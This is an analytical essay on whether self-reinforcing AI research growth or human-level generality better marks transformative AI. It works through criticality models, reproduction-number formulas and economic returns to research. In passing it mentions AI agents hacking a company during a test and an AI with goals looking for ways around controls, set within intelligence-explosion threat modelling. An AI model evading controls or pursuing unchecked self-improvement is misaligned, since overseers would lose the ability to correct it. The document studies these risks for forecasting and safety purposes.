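# Self-reinforcing capability growth or human-level generality: which milestone marks transformative AI?

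## The two candidate milestones and where they came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters estimating when it will arrive need a milestone, an event that signals such a revolution is approaching and is easier to recognise than the revolution itself. The two most discussed candidates are the point at which AI improves AI research so much that progress becomes self-reinforcing, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

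For decades few people had reason to choose between the two milestones, because in the best-known argument about the future of AI both happened at once. In 2026 the choice has practical consequences, because AI companies report that their models do a growing share of AI research while people still dispute whether those models count as general.

### Transformative AI

The usual definition comes from a charitable funder that was deciding how much to worry about AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough version and a detailed one. The rough version covers any AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that farming or industry brought about. The detailed version has three descriptions, and a system that fits any one of them qualifies:

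- AI that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
- A technology that consists of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

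Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. Both set a very high bar. The funder, Open Philanthropy, later published a note just to stress how large a change it meant, since others use "transformative" or "fourth industrial revolution" for much smaller changes.

The term "transformative AI" was new in that it didn't require a system to resemble a person. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms, such as "human-level AI" and AGI, imply that most of the concern should be about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Karnofsky allowed for a system that lacks many human abilities but still transforms the world, for instance by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test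 them.

A definition based on effects is a problem for forecasters because the effects have to appear first. By the time historians agree that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution is under way, a warning is useless. Karnofsky's detailed version partly avoids this problem by describing what AI could do, and its job criterion comes close to some definitions of AGI. None of the three descriptions mentions AI that improves AI.

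### AGI

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought the term AGI into wider use in 2002, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the word. Goertzel wanted a book title and a shared name for researchers who did not work on "narrow" AI, such as programs that only play backgammon. His loose definition covered systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems nobody anticipated when they were built. The definition does not compare these systems with humans or mention jobs.

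The human-level yardstick came from definitions of related terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described "high-level machine intelligence" as able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition of AGI that Karnofsky found on Wikipedia in 2016 was stricter, requiring success at any intellectual task a human can do. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

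These definitions set quite different standards. The Charter requires AI to outperform people, while Bostrom's definition requires it only to match a typical person. But the Charter asks for this only in "most" work, rather than in "any" task as Wikipedia's version did. It also doesn't limit the work to cognitive work, so read literally, it includes plumbing and nursing. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every fact about the next ten years and still give different dates for AGI. The definitions share the idea of human-level generality, meaning roughly human competence across the breadth of cognitive work.

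### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI contributing to the research that produces its successors. Usage differs widely on how much the AI has to contribute. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, reports that some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI on improving models, while others count only AI that pursues that improvement fully autonomously.

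In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told reporters that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more advanced form in September 2026, when it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. By "leads" Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. The most advanced form would be a loop with no people in it.

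Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a newsletter essay by an OpenAI employee, draws a useful distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the rails for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as the essay's author knows, this has never happened.

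That distinction is about who is in charge, not how fast capabilities grow, though the two are easy to confuse. The author expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year or so than any seen so far. Conversely, an AI laboratory with no human researchers could run for years on improvements that get smaller each time. When a company is said to have achieved RSI, forecasters should therefore ask whether this means that AI can carry out the research without humans or that progress is accelerating.

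### Levels and growth

Human-level generality is a level threshold, defined by what a system can do, while self-reinforcing capability growth is a growth threshold, which depends on how the system's abilities grow, and in particular on whether each gain produces a larger next gain.

Two savings accounts show the difference between the milestones. Anna has $100,000 earning 1% a year, Ben has $40,000 earning 6%, and each withdraws $150 a month. If the threshold is a balance of $100,000, Anna has reached it and Ben is far short of it. If the threshold is earning more interest than is withdrawn, only Ben has reached it. He earns $200 a month, so his balance grows by $50, and the next month's interest and growth are slightly larger. Anna earns about $83 a month, so her money is running out.

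The example also shows that we can infer little about timing from a growth threshold. Ben's savings growth is self-reinforcing, but at these rates he will still need more than 32 years to reach $100,000. His threshold also depends on how much he withdraws. It is $30,000 as long as he withdraws $150 a month, but if he starts to withdraw $300, it rises to $60,000, which puts him below it with the same money in the bank.

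For AI, the balance corresponds to ability, the interest to the help that better AI gives to research, and the withdrawals to research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* draws a similar contrast when it describes RSI as a method of growth and AGI as a level of capability. That is nearly right, but a process like RSI can run without crossing any threshold. The growth milestone is the point at which AI's help speeds up research more than the rising difficulty slows it down. In the newspaper's example, a system becomes 10% smarter and therefore 10% faster at making itself smarter. If the next improvement takes 20% more work than the last, it will still take longer to make, so the system is improving itself but has not reached the milestone.

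### How one event became two

The idea of self-improving machines is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy's Dartmouth project of the 1950s, which gave the field its name, included self-improvement among its topics, and Alan Turing had already compared the mind to a chain reaction in an atomic pile. But the argument people still cite came from the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing.

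*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

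Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs a better machine has taken one step, and nothing in the definition guarantees that the next step is as large. Good also put far more into his definition than his argument uses. His machine beats everyone at everything, including law and poetry, which is much more than AGI requires, yet the conclusion depends only on its skill at designing machines. General capability and self-reinforcing growth arrive together in Good's account because he made that capability part of the definition of the machine that starts the growth.

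Later authors dropped the unused part of the argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells it as a claim that machines will one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and doesn't mention them surpassing people at everything else. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term RSI, also wrote of a "seed AI". AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, explains this as an AI skilled enough at AI programming to start a process of self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence, and adds that it might not qualify as AGI at the start. Karnofsky similarly argued that AI able to automate human research and development, which he called PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement), would have explosive effects whether or not it was AGI.

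So people could see that a system might in theory reach one milestone without the other, well before anyone built one that did. The uneven abilities of real AI systems made this possibility more credible. As jasmi.news puts it, AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". AISafety.info expects this unevenness to last, with AI becoming vastly superhuman at some important tasks long before it is at least human-level at all of them.

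AI research in particular might get ahead because of how models are trained. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model produces an answer, a program checks whether it is correct, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The method works for code because a program can check it, and much of AI research consists of writing code. It is much harder to check in this way whether a negotiation went well or a patient felt listened to.

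METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) was the first outside look at a company's own research. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's central estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

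Even so, people remain in control of the research, and AI mostly assists them. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Evidence of the models' failures is patchier. Financial Express reports that leading models still lack full human-level versatility, physical agency and continuous autonomous reasoning, but this is a journalist's generalisation rather than a measurement. Salvaggio describes a more specific test, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers by human scientists and asked them to do the research from scratch. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the rest. They used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had become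 obviously fruitless. If that result holds more widely, AI capabilities are uneven even within AI research.

When abilities are this uneven, the single event Good described becomes two, and either could come first. A system that is superb at machine learning but mediocre at much else might cross the growth threshold and later produce AI with human-level generality. Or AI might match people at everything while research gets harder so quickly that self-reinforcing growth never starts. Only one of the two milestones may ever be reached.

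### Which event tells the most

People already read METR's assessment of Anthropic differently depending on the milestone they have in mind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *Iron Makes Iron* finds ample evidence of weak recursion in the same assessment and almost none of strong recursion. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, although its Charter defines the company's goal by a level of capability.

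These people could all be right about the facts, but they disagree about which fact to watch. A forecaster can estimate a milestone's date in advance and work forward to the date of the change, or wait for the milestone to happen and then estimate how much time is left. A good milestone narrows the range of dates on which the world might change. A poor one might come two years before the change or thirty, like Ben's $40,000, or come so late that the change is already visible, or pass without anyone being able to tell. The question is which event, if forecast or detected, would best help a forecaster estimate when the world will change.

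## What criticality means for AI research

The phrase "going critical," as applied to AI research, comes from nuclear physics, where it has an exact meaning. That meaning carries over to AI fairly well, but some of the intuitions that come with it don't.

### The chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them hit other uranium atoms and split those, while the rest escape or are absorbed by other material. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction is subcritical and dies away if k is below 1, critical and steady if k is exactly 1, and supercritical and growing if k is above 1.

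A subcritical pile of uranium still multiplies neutrons. Suppose k is 0.5 and one neutron enters from outside. On average it leads to half a neutron in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. Counting the first neutron, the total is 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k), or 2. At k = 0.9 the total is 10, and at k = 0.99 it is 100.

A steady supply of neutrons works the same way. In *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page from a US Department of Energy handbook on reactor theory, 100 neutrons enter a reactor in every generation and the multiplication factor, k, is 0.6. The population climbs from 100 to 160, then 196, then 218, and levels off at 250, which is 100/(1 − 0.6). If the supply stops, the population dwindles to zero.

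A process can amplify its input greatly without being critical. At k = 0.9, nine out of every ten neutrons come from the chain reaction, but the reaction would die out without the tenth, which comes from an outside source. Similarly, an AI company could owe most of its progress to AI and still be subcritical.

### From piles to minds and machines

Turing (1950) compared machines to an atomic pile when answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He suggested that an idea put into a machine might be like a neutron entering a pile that is too small, causing a disturbance that dies away. He thought most human minds were subcritical too, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they meet, but that a smallish proportion were supercritical and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be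 supercritical?"

Turing didn't answer the question, and he admitted that the passage wasn't a convincing argument. His comparison describes ideas multiplying within one mind, which isn't self-improvement, because a mind can keep producing ideas without getting better at producing them.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) applies the chain-reaction analogy to improvements rather than ideas. It describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the last control rod far enough out, the neutron multiplication factor, k, reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky concluded that a tiny difference in construction,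 between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006, makes an enormous difference in behaviour. If an AI's improvements regularly triggered further improvements, he suggested, one could ask what its average multiplication factor was.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used k as a metaphor for the return on investing thought in better thinking. He sketched three cases:

- With k well below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". The easy discoveries run out, each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and even machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann aren't worth their cost.
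- With k slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
- With k well above 1 and quick reinvestment there is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, and soon leaves human ability behind.

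The Chicago pile also shows why the words "quick reinvestment" matter. About 0.6% of neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products rather than from the fission itself. Without them, k in the pile would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The speed of growth therefore depends on the time between generations as well as on how far k is above 1.

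Yudkowsky had no formula for an AI's k, and his 2013 paper was largely an appeal for someone to work out the relevant returns.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers such a formula. Burtsev models an entire research operation, including its people, computers and testing procedures, rather than a single AI that rewrites itself. He measures the operation's capability, x, by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at the same quality and prices. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 in x means the tasks cost about 1% less.

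The speed at which x rises is the product of three factors:

speed of progress = baseline research productivity × ease of further progress × boost from AI

Baseline productivity comes from outside the loop, for example from the number of researchers. The other two factors change as x rises, and Burtsev describes how with four quantities:

- Recursive gain, a, is how strongly a rise in capability would boost research if nothing got lost along the way. With a = 3, a rise of 0.01 in x would make research 3% more productive.
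- Operational closure, χ (the Greek letter chi), is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and ends up in a successor system. With χ = 0.5, the 3% shrinks to 1.5%.
- Frontier hardening, σ (sigma), is how much harder further progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. With σ = 2, the same rise of 0.01 makes research 2% less productive.
- Delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement and its return as faster research.

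The reproduction number is R = χa/σ, which in this example is 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75. AI's help makes up for three quarters of the rise in difficulty, so research still gets slower as capability rises. When R is above 1, the help more than makes up for the rise in difficulty, so research speeds up.

Operational closure is different from autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. A company can have a high χ even if people check all of the AI's ideas, as long as they check quickly and the good ideas reach the next model. If most of a research operation's output fails the tests, its χ can be low even with no people involved.

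In this model, a lead in capability multiplies the way neutrons do in a pile. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead shrinks over time if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. Capability itself keeps rising in both cases.

The 1/(1 − k) formula also has a counterpart in AI research. Suppose a laboratory permanently raises its baseline productivity by 1%, and R and σ stay constant. Below the threshold, its lead eventually levels off at 1/(1 − R) times what it would have been without feedback from AI, just as the neutron population levels off with a steady supply. At R = 0.75, the lead is four times as large.

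### Faster research and the threshold

In Burtsev's model, a company can't reach criticality just by hiring more researchers. They find improvements sooner, but they also use up the easy ideas sooner, in the same proportion. Each 1% of progress still brings the same help from AI and the same rise in difficulty, so R doesn't change. Similarly, adding neutrons to a reactor from an outside source raises the neutron level but doesn't change the control-rod setting at which the reactor goes critical.

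Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of criticality. A well-funded laboratory with an R of 0.5 can progress faster than a poorly funded one with an R of 1.2. A one-off improvement in AI's usefulness or a rise in spending could produce the near-doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic, even with R below 1, so the estimate doesn't show whether the company's R is above 1.

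Burtsev allows an exception that seems to me larger than it looks at first sight.

Extra computing power can raise χ by letting a company test more of the ideas its AI produces, or it can shorten the development cycle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI laboratories often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments. Spending on computing power for experiments could move a company towards the threshold, but spending only on more of the same research would not.

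The delay also leaves the threshold unchanged, but it limits how fast a lead can grow above it. An improvement has to reach the next system before it can help produce another, so a lead can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, a lead can double every six months at best, and it grows more slowly if research is slower.

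### The same threshold in economics

Economists have derived the same threshold in a different way. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if a technology's growth rate rises with its level while outside inputs, such as human labour, are held fixed. If the growth rate stays constant, growth is exponential, and if it falls, progress fizzles out. They add that an acceleration may be only a spurt, since the strength of the feedback can change.

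Burtsev's condition is that a small lead grows. Without a delay, this is the same as the condition that progress speeds up. If one of two identical laboratories is a week ahead of the other, it stays a week ahead. Its lead in capability is one week's worth of progress, so that lead widens only if progress is speeding up.

The algebra gives the same answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard economic model of research, in which A is the level of AI technology:

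1. The increase in A per year is proportional to (research output)^λ × A^(1−β). The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β is positive and reflects ideas getting harder to find.
2. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research output is proportional to A^η, where η describes how much more research each computer yields as the technology improves.
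3. Putting the second statement into the first makes the yearly increase in A proportional to A^(λη + 1 − β).
4. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λη − β).

The growth rate therefore rises with A exactly when λη is greater than β. To compare this with Burtsev's model, let x be the natural logarithm of A, so the growth rate of A is the speed at which x rises. A 1% increase in A raises that speed by λη% through better AI and lowers it by β% through harder research. In Burtsev's terms, χa is λη and σ is β, so R = λη/β.

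Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose β is 1. If λη is 1.2, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%. If λη is 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 13%. Tadepalli's central estimate of r is just above 1, with a range that extends well to either side. A second condition applies while people still do part of the research.

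A value of 1 means something different for r or R than for the k of a pile. A pile whose neutrons increase by 5% in every generation has a k of 1.05 and is supercritical. But AI whose efficiency increases by 5% every month has an R of exactly 1, because R is above 1 only if the percentage itself keeps rising. The world economy grows by a roughly steady percentage, so it counts as slightly above 1 in Yudkowsky's metaphor but as exactly 1 by the economists' test.

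For the same reason, a claim that each gain in AI leads to a larger one means little without a unit. Suppose efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then to 3.8 and then to 6.8. The gains are 1, 1.8 and 3, so each is larger than the last. But in percentage terms they shrink from 100% to 90% to 79%, so the process is subcritical.

### A worked example

Burtsev ran his model with several values of a. He set today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current approach to AI at x = 1. He placed AGI at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than that, at 0.8. Two formulas describe how the loop changes along the way:

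χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x))

σ = 2/(1 − x)

Operational closure starts at 0.5 and rises quickly towards 1, so the pipeline loses less and less of each gain. Hardening starts at 2, reaches 4 at AGI, and grows without limit as x approaches 1. The delay is half a year. Without feedback from AI, the model reaches AGI after 24 years, in 2050, a date Burtsev chose to fit recent expert surveys.

With a = 3, R starts at 0.75. The rise in χ at first outweighs the rise in σ, so R passes 1 at about x = 0.11 and peaks near 1.06. Then χ has little room left to rise while research keeps getting harder, so R falls below 1 at about x = 0.30, ending the supercritical period long before AGI. By AGI, R is back to about 0.75.

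With a = 15, R starts at 3.75 and is still 1.5 at ASI. It drops below 1 only at about x = 0.87. The crossing times below are Burtsev's, and the values of R follow from his formulas.

| a | R at the start | Highest R | R at AGI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
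| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 1.49 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 3.72 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The feedback matters even when the process never comes close to critical. With a = 0.5, R stays below 0.2, yet ASI comes almost 22 years sooner than without feedback.

Crossing the threshold, however, can make little difference. With a = 3 and no delay, progress is only about 2% faster at the end of the supercritical period than at its beginning, and still slightly slower than at the start of the run. The delay makes this change even smaller, and no benchmark would detect it. If a is 2.8 instead of 3, R peaks at 0.99 and never reaches the threshold, but without the delay AGI arrives only about half a year later. Most of the 11 years that AI saves in the a = 3 scenario come from compensating for research getting harder, which AI does both below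 and above the threshold.

The dramatic scenarios are dramatic because R starts far above 1 and stays there for a long time. With a = 6 or a = 15, AI research is already supercritical in 2026, but AGI is still 8.4 or 4.5 years away, respectively. A forecaster who knew only that R had passed 1 could not tell which of these scenarios to expect, or whether R would soon fall back below 1, as it does with a = 3.

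None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev says no direct estimates exist for a, for how steeply χ rises, or for how quickly research gets harder, and that he chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour. He also placed AGI and ASI on the scale by hand. The baseline comes from surveys that didn't ask experts to imagine a world where AI doesn't help with research, so their dates probably already include some of the feedback that the model adds.

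The return to subcriticality near x = 1 is also an assumption. Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI has a fixed limit and that research becomes infinitely hard near it, so no bounded feedback can keep growth supercritical all the way there. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and R at once, so there might be several supercritical periods with lulls between them.

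A shortage of hardware can also slow AI that would otherwise improve quickly. In a variant of the a = 3 scenario, Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about a quarter each year. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when the software is ready, hardware never causes a delay. If it is twice what AGI needs, the wait for ASI is longer, and if it is only three quarters of what AGI needs, AGI itself is delayed. R at any given level of capability is the same in all three cases.

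### Laboratories that are critical only together

AI companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use the same tools, so an improvement at one often helps another. Several companies can therefore be supercritical together even if none would be alone.

Two laboratories that each have an R of 0.7 can sustain growth together even if neither could alone. At either one by itself, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.7, then 0.49, and so on toward zero. If a gain of 1 at each laboratory also produces 0.4 at the other, the total further gain is 1.1, then 1.21, and it keeps growing. For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these figures in a matrix, a table showing how much a gain at each laboratory yields at every other, relative to how hard research has become for the one that receives it. The matrix's spectral radius, the largest factor by which it can keep multiplying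 gains, replaces R.

He compares three such networks, all based on the a = 3 scenario:

- Closed laboratories share little, and the leading one starts with an R of exactly 1. They reach AGI after 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later.
- In an open ecosystem every laboratory starts below 1 and research effort is 20% lower, but improvements spread easily. AGI comes after 9.75 years and ASI only 2.8 years later.
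- Competing global blocs put in 20% more effort than the reference scenario, and each starts below 1, but together they reach about 1.15. Improvements take a year to pass through the loop. AGI comes first in this case, after about 9 years, but ASI takes another 4.45.

Burtsev picked the strength of the sharing by hand, so the ranking is no use as a prediction about openness. But the arithmetic behind it is sound, so an evaluator who checks one company at a time could correctly find that every company is subcritical and miss that the industry as a whole has reached the threshold.

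Yudkowsky had described a similar possibility in 2013, which he called an extremely global takeoff, where AIs trade improvements so freely that the whole population takes off although no single AI could do so alone. He thought a local takeoff was more likely because he expected returns so large that the first project to reach them would leave the others behind.

### Where the analogy breaks down

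The Chicago pile's sharp threshold is the most misleading part of the comparison with AI research. A k of 1.0006 was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes because so many generations of neutrons fit into that time. AI research cycles are far slower. If each one takes half a year, a lead with an R of 1.0006 needs at least 577 years to double, and an R of 0.9994 would look the same to anyone alive. How far R rises above 1 and how many cycles it stays there are what matter for AI, so the moment of crossing is much less important than it was to Fermi.

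A second difference is that the builders of a pile set its k by choosing the number of layers and the position of the rods, and the neutrons don't change that arrangement. In AI research, each advance changes R itself, by making the models more useful, using up ideas, or opening a new line of research. Fermi could calculate the critical layer in advance because he understood uranium, but nobody can do the same for AI because, as Yudkowsky wrote, we lack a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve cognitive algorithms.

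He also says in a footnote to the 2013 paper that he is not arguing by analogy. Scientific discoveries don't repeat the way fissions do, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same code twice, so any multiplication factor for AI is an average over very different events. Uranium also doesn't resist a control rod, whereas an AI with goals might look for a way around an obstacle, and so might the company that runs it. If slow testing keeps χ low, the company has a strong incentive to speed up the testing.

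The third difference bears on the choice between milestones. Burtsev writes that the transition to self-amplifying progress need not come at any particular level of capability. This is true in that two laboratories with equally capable AI can have different values of R. But in his scenarios χ depends only on capability, so once the other parameters are fixed, the system crosses the threshold when its capability reaches a definite level (x = 0.11 in the a = 3 case).

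The a = 3 result depends entirely on this assumption. If χ stayed at its starting value of 0.5, R would begin at 0.75 and only fall, and the process would never become supercritical. One good reason to expect χ to rise is that more capable AI should make fewer mistakes that people have to catch. But Burtsev mentions that human review and experimental capacity may become bottlenecks as AI produces more ideas, in which case χ could fall even as the models improve.

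An older dispute concerns how capable an AI must be to reach the threshold. Yudkowsky thought that an AI less intelligent than human computer scientists might still start an intelligence explosion by making many more small improvements and immediately using each one to make further improvements. He also described the opposing view that AI can't contribute much until it can do real computer science, just as a mouse would do no better than chance at redesigning mice.

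## The case for self-reinforcing growth as the milestone

Nobody yet knows whether AI has to match a good computer scientist before its improvements start to compound. But several people who build the most capable systems already treat that compounding, rather than AGI, as the event to prepare for.

### Who steers by this milestone

Employees of AI companies form the largest group. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the newsletter thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

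The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) overstates the letter by attributing to it the claim that companies are close to *fully* automating AI research.

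Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and in September called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He warns that this, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Neither reason depends on AI matching people at everything. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

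The most detailed statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use the economists' threshold, returns to research (r) above 1. They think AI's help is not yet strong enough to set off an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close.

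Clark and a colleague, Favaro, had already written *When AI builds itself* (2026) about Anthropic's progress towards recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues draw on it for the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes, and for evidence that AI is sometimes better than experts at judging which research steps to take next.

### Human level and the pace of progress

People who expect a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, have often expected it to start at around human level. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked why that level should be special. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists this "anthropocentric" objection among his reasons for doubting that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. The objection also undermines AGI as a milestone. If AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better and nothing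 else changes, there is no particular reason to expect the pace of progress to change.

The pace of progress changes when AI's help starts to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, states this condition only in terms of research effort and the quality of algorithms, without mentioning people. Chan and colleagues call the resulting acceleration a "qualitative shift" from the fast but largely steady progress of recent years. Burtsev holds that the threshold need not fall at any given level of capability.

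However, a process that barely crosses the threshold accelerates too slowly for anyone to notice, as Burtsev's a = 3 scenario showed. The argument therefore holds only if AI research ends up well above the threshold.

Another argument for treating human level as special might explain why machines would improve quickly, but it doesn't explain why that rapid improvement would start at human level. Everitt and colleagues cite the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages. Bacteria evolve both their hardware and their software, people evolve their hardware but can redesign their software by learning, and an AGI could redesign both. But a program far less able than a person also has hardware and software that somebody designed.

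A better reply is that AI's abilities might level off near those of the people it learns from, because current AI learns largely from human work. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace past 2028, and people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to systems more capable than themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids these limits in mathematics and coding, and it suits AI research too, but biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. AI might therefore stall at human level in some fields and pass it almost unnoticed in AI research.

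Human level may also matter because human researchers are the input that AI replaces. Their time limits progress until AI can match them, at which point companies can run copies of it in their place. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research institute Forethought also expects very rapid progress to follow from AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour".

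All that labour might not speed up AI research proportionally, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today. That's plausible, but it doesn't follow that having ten times as many would speed progress up by a similar factor. A restaurant that loses nine of its ten cooks will serve far fewer meals, but hiring 90 more for the same stoves won't let it serve ten times as many.

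So human-level ability matters, but the relevant ability is that of human AI researchers. AI could reach this milestone without also being able to teach a class or settle a strike.

### A narrow set of tasks

The gap between the two milestones depends on how much of human ability AI research requires. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

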